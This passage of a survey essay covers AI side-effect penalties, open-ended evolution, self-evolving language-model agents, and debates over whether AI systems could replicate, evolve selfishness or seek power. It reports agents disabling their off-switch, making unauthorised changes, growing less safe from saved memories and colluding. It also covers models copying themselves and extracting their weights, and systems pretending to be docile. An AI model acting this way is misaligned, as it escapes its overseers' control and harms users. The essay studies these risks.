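Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same world afterwards. Their method rewards an agent for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete possible future tasks. On its own, this reward would give the agent a reason to take food from someone eating it, since a future task might involve the food. They therefore leave out tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. They also treat every possible final state as an equally likely future task, which is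 simple but gives an unimportant arrangement of objects as much weight as an important one.

### Penalties that discourage useful change

Some tasks require permanent changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which means breaking eggs. If an agent earns a bonus for being able to return the world to its starting state, it loses the whole bonus when it breaks the first egg. The bonus then gives it no reason to avoid other permanent damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

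AUP at least takes the size of a change into account, but it penalizes improvements as well as damage. It would penalize an agent for repairing a broken machine, because the repair would make many goals easier to achieve. Penalizing only losses would avoid this, but in Turner and colleagues' tests, agents trained that way disabled their off-switch. The designer can raise the reward for the repair or lower $\lambda$, but either change also makes the agent more likely to cause damage along the way.

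Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty for language-model agents, making it stricter after each violation and less strict after safe actions. Another approach is to list the changes the agent may make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models, since overtaken by newer ones, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of authorised changes. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked what the user meant. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. A list avoids the problems of a do-nothing baseline, but someone has to write one for every task.

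### When the training process changes the world

In some well-known experiments, the surroundings become steadily more complex although the agents don't change them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an algorithm that creates obstacle courses for two-legged walkers while the walkers learn to cross them. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), the algorithm makes altered copies of courses on which a walker has achieved a minimum score. It also tests every walker on every course and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

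*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a vast range of automatically generated 3D worlds and games. Each generation of agents learns from the best agent of the previous generation. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a later method that looks for the levels and opponents on which an agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In a laser-tag game, this method gave the agent levels with more and more walls as training went on. In all of these systems, the agents' progress influences which levels come next, but the training process makes the levels. In POET, for example, a separate part of the system alters the courses, and the walkers don't move the obstacles themselves.

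## Language-model agents that choose their own goals or change themselves

In hide-and-seek and SafeLife, designers fixed the agents' goals. Researchers can also let a language-model agent choose its own goals. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model usually stays the same, so whatever the agent learns has to be kept in that input or in files it can reopen later.

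Such a loop can run forever, like the copying loop of a Tierran program, but the agent may find nothing to do or fail to build on what it did before.

### Agents without a task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the model Qwen3-4B tools to read, write and list files. In each run, the agent could propose a task, solve it and save notes for later runs. Over several runs without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data.

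The agent also sometimes proposed the same task again because it hadn't recorded finishing it, or had saved the result without the task. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it responded but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off. It never built its programs into a larger project. Nachkov and colleagues say that models like this one aren't designed to build on earlier goals, but they only describe the runs and didn't measure this. Qwen3-4B was small even for 2025, and far stronger models were available by late 2026, so its failures are weak evidence about current agents.

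Larger models did build on their own work. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. Szeider told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Their only tools were a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next and a way to send messages to the operator.

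In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 started with notes on ants, which mark good paths with pheromones. It then proposed a negative pheromone for bad paths, turned the idea into an algorithm, analysed it mathematically and wrote code to test it. It couldn't run the code, but it found four bugs by working through it. In four other runs, agents experimented on themselves, such as by trying to predict their own next action. In the remaining seven, they wrote about their own nature. Agents set themselves projects in all six runs of GPT-5 and o3, and wrote about their own nature in all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1.

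These agents had no way to acquire resources or affect one another, and every run ended after ten cycles. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so the results don't show what a model does without that encouragement.

In October 2026, researchers at MIT placed copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on an isolated virtual island without a task or goal, according to Leong's *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results* (2026). Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) reports that the 13 agents began inventing challenges for themselves, and that the researchers saw the hallmarks of play. An agent can finish a challenge it has set itself, so play doesn't have to lead to ever larger changes to the island. Maps of the island over a long run would show whether it did.

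In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents on the chat platform Discord at first did almost nothing except react to messages. Under their software's default prompt, the agent had no independent goals and was not supposed to pursue replication or resources. The agents became more active after the researchers made changes, but the activity didn't become self-sustaining. Their unprompted writing became more distinctive between early April and mid-May and stayed that way through June, though they continued to sound alike in conversation.

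Removing an agent's task while it is working does not reliably stop it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took 400 situations from simulated housework, science experiments and shopping, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". Models often chose an ordinary next action anyway, and some did so after noting that the task was missing. They could still see their earlier steps, so they may have been continuing what they had started.

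Designers can instead limit which tasks an agent may choose. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own tasks, but its policy allowed only inspection, reporting, tool creation and reversible maintenance.

None of these agents reproduced or competed for resources they needed to survive, so they had little in common with the evolving populations. TerraLingua is more like those populations. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes it as a society of language agents with finite lifespans and limited resources, in a world that isn't reset between tasks. Runs long enough to reveal a slow decline could show whether language agents use up their shared resources.

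### Habitats: a population of goals

In a system from Google DeepMind, the goals themselves evolve. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a population in which each member has two parts: a reward function, written as a small Python program, and a policy, the behaviour that an agent learned from that reward. In every generation, the system tests each policy on each reward. If $F_{ki}$ is the score of policy $k$ on reward $i$, pair $i$ survives only if

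$$F_{ii} = \max_k F_{ki} \quad \text{and} \quad F_{ii} > F_{\text{random},i}.$$

A policy must therefore do at least as well on its own reward as every other policy in the population, and better than random behaviour. An invented example with three pairs shows the effect:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Policy B | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Policy C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
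| Random behaviour | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Pairs A and B survive, but pair C does not survive because policy A scores 6 on reward C, while the policy trained for that reward scores 5.

A language model called the Planner then uses the survivors and their scores to decide how many new rewards to create, which survivors to base them on and what kind of behaviour to aim for. A separately prompted model, the Mutator, writes the code for each reward. The researchers tested the system on a card game with no built-in goal and on three simulated bodies. One of these, a running robot called Cheetah, learned to gallop backwards.

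Bolouri and colleagues measured diversity by how much the policies' scores across all the rewards differed. Habitats' final populations averaged 0.38. The average was 0.22 without the Planner, and 0.16 when the model wrote each reward independently, without using the survivors. Before rounding, Habitats' average was 1.8 times the first baseline and 2.5 times the second. There were only three runs per environment, and the scores aren't strictly comparable because each method's policies were tested on rewards produced by that method.

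A test on ten new card tasks avoids that problem. For each method, the researchers trained an agent to switch between 15 evolved policies. After 10,000 episodes, the Habitats agent won about 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The agents based on the two baselines won 53% and 47%.

Policies in Habitats can displace one another. In one card run, a policy trained to solve arithmetic patterns also did best on several other rewards, which eliminated the specialists trained for them. Diversity fell, then recovered as the Planner requested new kinds of reward. The specialists disappeared because of the researchers' survival rule, not because they lost space or food. Similarly, warriors in Digital Red Queen fought because of how the researchers scored them.

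Habitats provides evidence about changing goals but not about reshaped environments, because the rules for how actions change the world stay fixed. A robot that gallops backwards, for example, leaves nothing in the environment that the next policy can use. The longest runs lasted 30 generations, and Bolouri and colleagues don't claim that the process is unbounded.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let goals change in a world that the agents affect. Simulated creatures, which aren't language models, eat plants that grow, reproduce and compete for space. Each creature inherits reward values and an expectation of how much reward it will receive from its mother, then passes on versions updated by its own experience. The population learned to abandon a harmful behaviour that was rewarding at first, without any explicit reward for survival. Changing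 goals can therefore help a population adjust to its surroundings, even without a planner.

### Harmless memories that make agents less safe

Agents can also change without choosing new goals, by saving records of their work and consulting them later. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models save experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. In the main tests, the agents complied more often after gaining this experience, with all seven models and on all three benchmarks.

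Reading a longer prompt might have caused this by itself. As a control, the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
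| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control works like the sham runs in *Genesis*, and it shows that the content of the memories mattered. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of completed tasks encourage an agent to act and give it no examples of refusing. But some of the increase reflects greater competence. In up to 17% of the newly unsafe cases in the browser test, and 18% to 39% in a household test, the agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because its output was in the wrong format, and experience mainly helped it get the format right.

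Saving refusals as well as completed tasks made the agents safer, but they then also refused harmless requests more often.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and saving strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

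Memories can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on test requests had become much less safe. This was one simulation with ten test requests, so it shows that a single event can have this effect but not how often it does.

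### Habits that spread after success

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that read a history of their own choices and rewards. The agents solved mathematics problems either directly, at a cost of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth its extra cost on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

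$$\frac{0.7-0.2}{1.2} \approx 42 \text{ percentage points},$$

but on a hard problem 10 points are enough.

The agents practised on easy problems, where skipping the tool usually made sense, and then faced hard ones. A version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to use the tool did so on 57.3% of hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. This looks more like a bad habit learned on easy problems and misapplied to hard ones than a loss of alignment, which is how Han and colleagues describe it.

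In their second experiment, eight agents could see one another's choices. In each of three rounds, an agent could collude or abstain. Abstaining left its capital unchanged. Colluding multiplied its capital by 1.2 if enough agents joined in and by 0.8 otherwise, so colluding increased capital on average only if the chance of success was above one half.

Suppose each of the other seven agents colludes with probability one half. If success requires four colluders, at least three of the others have to join in, which happens 77% of the time. If it requires six, at least five have to, which happens only 23% of the time. Collusion is then profitable in the first case but not the second.

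Collusion spread when it needed only two or four agents to succeed, and declined, often almost to zero, when it needed six or eight. When four agents were needed, training against collusion had reduced the initial rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate then rose again. In Avida, limited resources gave rare types an advantage, so several could coexist. Among the language-model agents, a choice became more rewarding as it became more common, so the group tended towards one behaviour.

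### Tools and workflows that agents keep

An agent that writes a program for one task can save the program for the next. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to make a tool, and the second was riskier. For example, the first task might be to unpack an archive file, and the second to unpack another archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite something important.

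On average, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of all cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check when using it. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", but only GPT-4o reached 76%, and the other models ranged from 56% to 68%. A comparison with agents that wrote a new tool for every task would show how much of the problem comes from reuse and how much from careless programming.

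Shao and colleagues also used a search algorithm to improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. After 20 rounds of selecting workflows for how well they solved programming problems, the best one wrote three answers and combined them. With this workflow, the agent refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3% before the search. The combining step favoured detailed, complete answers, which are useful in ordinary programming but more dangerous when the request is harmful.

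### Unsafe programs that stay in use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens when the conditions that a useful change depends on no longer hold. Language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check whether an action was authorised. The original program checked before every action. A more efficient version saved the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed. It passed all the tests until the researchers introduced permissions that someone else could withdraw without changing the token. The more efficient version then kept acting without authorisation, while the original still worked correctly.

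The researchers ran 48 histories with two existing systems for evolving programs, which keep an archive of versions and their scores. In 22 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive contained a correct alternative. When the researchers retested the archived programs and updated their scores, the systems no longer selected any program that was unsafe on the original tests, but in three of the 48 histories they selected one that was unsafe on a separate set of tests. All 22 failures involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often wrote programs that failed to do permitted work.

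Old scores were one cause. Another was a common rule that keeps the current program running even when it and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. In a direct comparison, restoring the founder fixed all 14 such cases, while keeping the current program fixed none.

Which version the model edits also matters. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had the models that wrote them try to repair them over six generations. When the models edited the latest version each time, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end. When they edited the original program each time, only one was. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while another model repaired its programs either way.

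The programs could be kept safe without losing their improvements. With either full testing or a return to an earlier version that still passed the tests, the final programs were all correct and used over 43% fewer resources to run than the founder, not counting the resources used for testing.

### How far memories and tools resemble an inherited environment

A saved memory or tool resembles a beaver's dam because it outlasts the activity that produced it and affects what happens later. Saving one changes the conditions the agent will face, which meets Laland and colleagues' first criterion for niche construction. In the decay equation, $k$ is zero for a saved file because the file lasts until someone or something deletes it.

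The effects of what an agent saves don't have to grow without limit, because the agent may read only part of it. Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved three entries at a time, which may help explain why unsafe behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off in most of their runs. It kept rising in some longer runs of about 800 steps, and was higher when agents retrieved more entries at once.

These agents resemble niche constructors but don't meet the second criterion, which requires an influence on selection. A beaver dam changes which beavers leave the most descendants. In the memory experiments, one unchanged model reads its own notes, and no competing types reproduce or die out. This is learning, although the researchers sometimes call it evolution. The programs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did vary and compete to be used, but they inherited code, not their surroundings. The researchers,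 not the programs, changed the rules about permissions.

A memory is also usually private, so it can't make another agent's habitat unusable. The history in the collusion experiment was an exception, since every agent could read it and some agents' choices changed which choices gave the others the highest payoff. *Conversable Complexity* describes another case, Agents of Chaos, in which six agents with persistent storage exchanged procedures and influenced one another through things they had made. In settings like these, testing one model alone can miss much of what happens. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that safety analysis should cover the whole system of agents, their environment and the feedback between them.

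### Spore.fun: reproduction in a real market

The agents in Spore.fun, the cryptocurrency experiment that Hu and Rong studied, had to reproduce, and nobody could reset their surroundings. Each agent launched its own digital token and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how often to post on social media. An agent whose token didn't reach that value in a set period was supposed to delete itself.

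The original agent had two offspring, which had six between them. Those six had four, and those four had one. The average number of offspring per agent was therefore 2, then 3, then about 0.67, then 0.25. A lineage shrinks when this average stays below one.

Hu and Rong found that a major threat came from automated traders called snipers, which watched for new launches and immediately bought up the first tokens, driving away other buyers. The developers responded by spreading money over seven possible launches, and later by having agents abandon any launch where the early trading looked suspicious. Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra. But people wrote these defences, while resistance to parasites in Tierra arose by mutation, so the episode isn't evidence that the agents evolved.

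Hu and Rong also describe how the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, diverged although their code was identical. Adam rejected a proposal to let people help design its descendants, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories. That is plausible, but language models often give different answers to the same question, so one disagreement can't establish the cause. Memory was also a weakness, because users could repeat an insult until an agent began using it.

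The agents depended on others. The social network X limited how much they could post, the developers could shut any of them down, and their income came from traders whose interest rose and fell with online hype. Only the original agent survived, and in May 2025 its token was worth $1.1 million, more than twice the threshold for reproduction.

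## Whether results from evolving programs apply to AI agents

Spore.fun's agents could reproduce only if traders bought their tokens. Most AI systems don't reproduce. Companies train them, sell access and replace them with newer versions. But the systems still compete, and some researchers think this competition could have the same effects as natural selection in a world like Tierra.

### The argument from natural selection

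The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a detailed case for this in 2023. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise it before criticising it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse what works.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
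4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, which are unlikely to hold between humans and advanced AI.
6. AI systems will be faster and more capable than people, so selfish ones could displace us.

"Selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the agents that best help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

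The first three steps are the conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, shows how little they settle by themselves:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \overline{w\,\delta}}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a system's value for the trait, $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\delta$ is how much those copies differ from it on average, and bars denote population averages. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes made during copying.

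Suppose that half of all AI systems resist correction. If each resistant system leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the resistant share rises to 75%. If developers prefer systems that accept correction, and the copy numbers are swapped, the share falls to 25%. If the copy numbers are the same as in the first case, but developers retrain a third of the resistant systems' copies to accept correction, the share stays at 50%. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, so they aren't enough to predict whether resistance to correction will spread, which depends on who copies the systems and what they change.

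### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich make a similar point using domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what reproduces.

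They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as some breeders select dogs for fighting. They also don't think market competition has to erode safety. Flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed, partly because of regulation and, in aviation, because passengers avoid airlines with poor safety records. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. But farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about genes, though they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety.

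In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can fail because breeders can test only how complex AI systems behave, and those tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in a million tasks, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If people then use it for a million tasks a day, it will fail about once a day. Müller and colleagues also think that making a system more useful tends to make it harder to control.

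Intelligent selectors can also choose the wrong criterion. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares blind evolution with evolution that agents direct themselves, warns that more capable systems may reach the behaviour favoured by a mistaken criterion sooner, without correcting the mistake. In a small example, Shao and colleagues evolved a coding workflow by selecting for solving problems, and it became much more willing to write harmful code. This supports the claim that breeding can go wrong, but not that it produces selfishness, since an agent that carries out harmful requests is, if anything, too obedient.

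Deception is a harder case, because an AI system that understood how developers select systems could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with this motive would already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary explanation, but deception could still be dangerous. Müller and colleagues allow that it may emerge from training, and argue that it could then help AI systems gain the ability to replicate outside human control.

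### Whether AI agents can reproduce and evolve

Animals "go feral" when they escape human control and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they did the equivalent by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely this is.

Models already have some of the necessary abilities. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they could by then set up cloud servers, write self-propagating code and extract their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from computers with simple security. Müller and colleagues cite a later experiment in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them.

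Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that models can't evolve by copying their weights exactly, because exact copies give selection no variation to act on. Hintze therefore looked for ways of reproducing that introduce errors. In the main method, a small language model outputs a string of computer code, which serves as its genome. A simulator runs the code, which trains a new model to output the same string. The simulator then prompts the new model for its genome, and the cycle repeats. Models choose each character partly at random, so they sometimes make mistakes, and their offspring inherit the mistakes.

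The first such replicator, written by Claude Opus 5.5, was 1,791 characters long. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal. Hintze then built a less accurate copier whose settings could mutate without breaking the program. Each of 100 models had the same computing budget, so those that used less computation per copy could leave more offspring, and more of the offspring worked if the copying was accurate. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Language models can therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions, at least when they are tiny and live in an enclosed system that trains and runs them.

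Another lineage carried instructions for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected its members only for their score, and one played perfectly after 107 steps. Traits that nobody selected for tended to decay. In a lineage that carried 100 facts, for example, 26 had mutated after 300 steps. An evolving AI lineage might lose its designers' values in the same way, even if selfishness brought it no advantage.

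Hintze also tried letting models copy their own weights with random changes, using 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The models got only slightly better at the block game. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but 12 evolved to switch mutation off. In those 12, a small change turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this change spread because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. These populations could still reproduce but could no longer adapt.

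This supports the reply that error correction can stop evolution. Error correction may not prevent displacement, though, because a program that never changes can still fill every computer it can reach. In Tierra runs without mutation, hosts and parasites kept competing for memory.

Evolving large models by retraining them would also take a lot of computing time. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models. After about two days of training on a rented processor, the new model beat chance on standard tests by only about a third as much as Qwen3-0.6B did. Training 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

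But two agents with identical weights can still differ in their instructions, memories or tools, which are very easy to copy. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that AI systems could also pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves, instead of waiting for useful mutations. Hintze suggests copying a model's weights and then training the copy on inherited text that varies between lineages, but hasn't tested this.

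The conditions for evolution therefore depend on the system:

| System | Copies itself? | Heritable variation | Competes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | No, companies copy them | Mostly developers' changes | Customers and computing power |
| A model that copies its weights exactly | Yes | None | Computers it can reach |
| Hintze's retrained models | Yes, inside the box | Copying errors | Places in the next generation |
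| Spore.fun agents | Yes, using tools people built | Randomly altered settings | Traders' money |
| One agent that saves memories | No | None between generations | Usually nothing |

Commercial models meet the conditions only because people reproduce them, so Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding fits them best. The agents in Spore.fun came closer to reproducing without human control, but the developers could still shut them down.

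Computer worms and viruses provide some evidence about how self-copying software fares in the wild. A commenter on Boudry's newsletter points out that they have circulated since the 1980s without taking over the internet, because an industry works against them. Boudry and Friederich note, however, that most computer viruses have no source of mutations. Their history shows that people can contain software that copies itself, but it is weaker evidence about software that also adapts.

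*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing whether an AI model and the system around it together contain a working evolutionary process. Looking only at the model could miss variation in its memories and tools, or selection by another program.

### Whether restraint would extend to humans

Evolution doesn't always produce greedy behavior. Some of Hamon and colleagues' foragers evolved to leave food uneaten, and stealing stayed uncommon among Jha and colleagues' programs. Both results count against a claim in an abstract by Müller and colleagues, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, that uncontrolled selection "reliably" produces cheating and parasitism.

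Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of cooperation wouldn't protect people. Relatives help one another because they share genes, but AI systems would be more closely related to each other than to us. Under Hamilton's rule, an AI would have so little relatedness to a human that a costly act of help wouldn't be worthwhile for it, even if the human benefited greatly. Animals also trade favours, but an AI far more capable than any human might gain little from our help.

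The experiments mostly fit this answer. The foragers' restraint probably helped their own offspring, and programs that didn't steal still overwrote their neighbours. Neither case shows restraint evolving for the benefit of a different kind of creature. Dogs did evolve friendliness towards another species, but people controlled which dogs bred. So for AI systems to evolve cooperation with humans, humans probably have to keep some influence over which systems spread.

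### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines could make the Earth uninhabitable even if their designers gave them good goals. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the argument to machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Such machinery consists of many parts, including hardware and code, which change as factories make new hardware and programs learn.
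2. These parts affect their surroundings in ways that nobody planned, and some of the effects help parts of the same kind to last or multiply.
3. Parts with such effects become more common, whatever the system's goals are.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of these effects to stop this.
5. Machines need different conditions from living things, so the environment eventually becomes one in which people can't survive.

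This is niche construction on a planetary scale, and selection acts on whole agents and on their parts, some of which might never reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a 2026 model in which things that persist without reproducing can evolve by changing their surroundings. The model makes the third step more plausible, but it is deliberately abstract and doesn't represent machinery.

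Several experiments also show that unplanned effects can add up, as the deaths on land did in Bejjani and colleagues' beach world. But the damage there harmed the population that caused it, whereas Landry and Ellen's argument depends on changes that suit machines and harm living things.

How far such changes go depends on how quickly they are made and undone. In the calculation based on Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's model, construction levelled off when decay was fast enough. Landry and Ellen would therefore need to show that machinery changes the environment faster than natural processes, people and the machinery's own controls can restore it.

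The fourth step seems to be the weakest. A control system doesn't have to predict every effect to keep conditions within limits. A thermostat can keep a room warm without detecting which windows are open, but only because it measures the temperature and controls a strong enough heater. Landry and Ellen can reply that no one could measure everything that matters for life, or correct it all in time. That might be true, but it is a claim about particular measurements and repairs, which a general limit on prediction doesn't prove.

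Critics who commented on *The Control Problem*, Ellen's longer statement of the case, thought the outcome was plausible but not logically inevitable. One asked why machines would need to convert the whole Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that the argument is about effects the machines don't plan, not about robots making a plan. A critic also suggested India's cattle as an example of lasting restraint, since most Hindus could eat cows but don't. Ellen rejected comparisons with present-day society because the argument is about self-sufficient machines.

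*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without taking a position on whether it is true, though its writer reports becoming less sceptical after studying it. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong, because in many of them changes to the environment levelled off or reversed.

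### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues more cautiously about searches meant to keep producing new things. It distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue.

In an ordinary search, the reward is usually close to the desired result. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for example, can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward may instead be a guess about what will lead to the desired result. Someone who wants the search to produce intelligence may reward survival and reproduction, hoping that intelligence will help with both.

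Agents that can learn may also pursue something other than what the search rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favored reproduction, and people evolved desires for food and sex that used to promote it. People still have those desires, but they now use birth control and overeat to the point of ill health.

A designer's reward can have unintended results even when agents have no desires. In an early experiment, Hintze selected parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

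Designers could restrict what a search explores, but Ecoffet and colleagues expect this to make the search less creative. They compare a society where scientists study and share whatever they like with one where a central agency decides what they can study and share. The first would probably discover more, including more effective weapons. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints can stop working as the system changes, so designers would have to keep updating them.

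These gaps aren't always harmful. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans don't devote themselves to reproduction. Evolution also isn't always hard to steer. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, although other interventions, such as releasing cane toads in Australia, have gone badly.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable an open-ended search is by running it for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random events, and comparing the results. In Olson and colleagues' Avida runs, the number of species recovered after a disaster, but the division of work between them did not. This hints that such a comparison might show that a designer can predict how diverse a system will be without knowing which agents it will contain.

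### Why one agent might seek resources

Another argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is what philosophers call instrumental convergence. It holds that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent that plans well would tend to pursue both. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The argument doesn't depend on evolution, since it would apply even to an agent with no rivals, ancestors or offspring.

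Suppose an agent has to fetch coffee and expects a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%. An agent that cares only about the coffee should therefore disable the switch, but one that also cares about leaving people in control should leave it alone if it gives that more weight than a 10-percentage-point gain. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that understands its situation, chooses actions for their results and has no other aim that outweighs the advantage.

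*The convergent dynamic we missed* distinguishes between an agent whose own planning leads it to seek resources and substrate-needs convergence, in which selection from outside favours parts that happen to obtain them. Stopping mutation or keeping control of reproduction could prevent AI systems from evolving selfishness, but it wouldn't stop a single agent from working out that it needs more computers.

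Researchers disagree about how strong this argument is. Boudry calls it weak and speculative in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and the Quillette article argues that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Ecoffet and colleagues find strong philosophical support for one of its premises, that an agent can be very capable whatever its goal is, but they observe that people can question the desires evolution gave them.

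The evolution experiments don't test this argument, which is about an agent that can recognise the value of a resource without having been rewarded for taking it. The program in Tierra that gained processor time by requesting extra memory wasn't planning anything. The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek came closer to being such an agent when they learned to lock ramps, but they learned this over millions of games in which locking them led to more reward.

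## How bounded an AI agent's task should be

If an agent might work out that it needs more computers, one precaution is to give it a task that needs few. A bounded task has limits on its duration, scope, resources or permitted effects. Designers can also limit how much the agent has to produce, but limiting one of these doesn't limit the others.

### What a designer can limit

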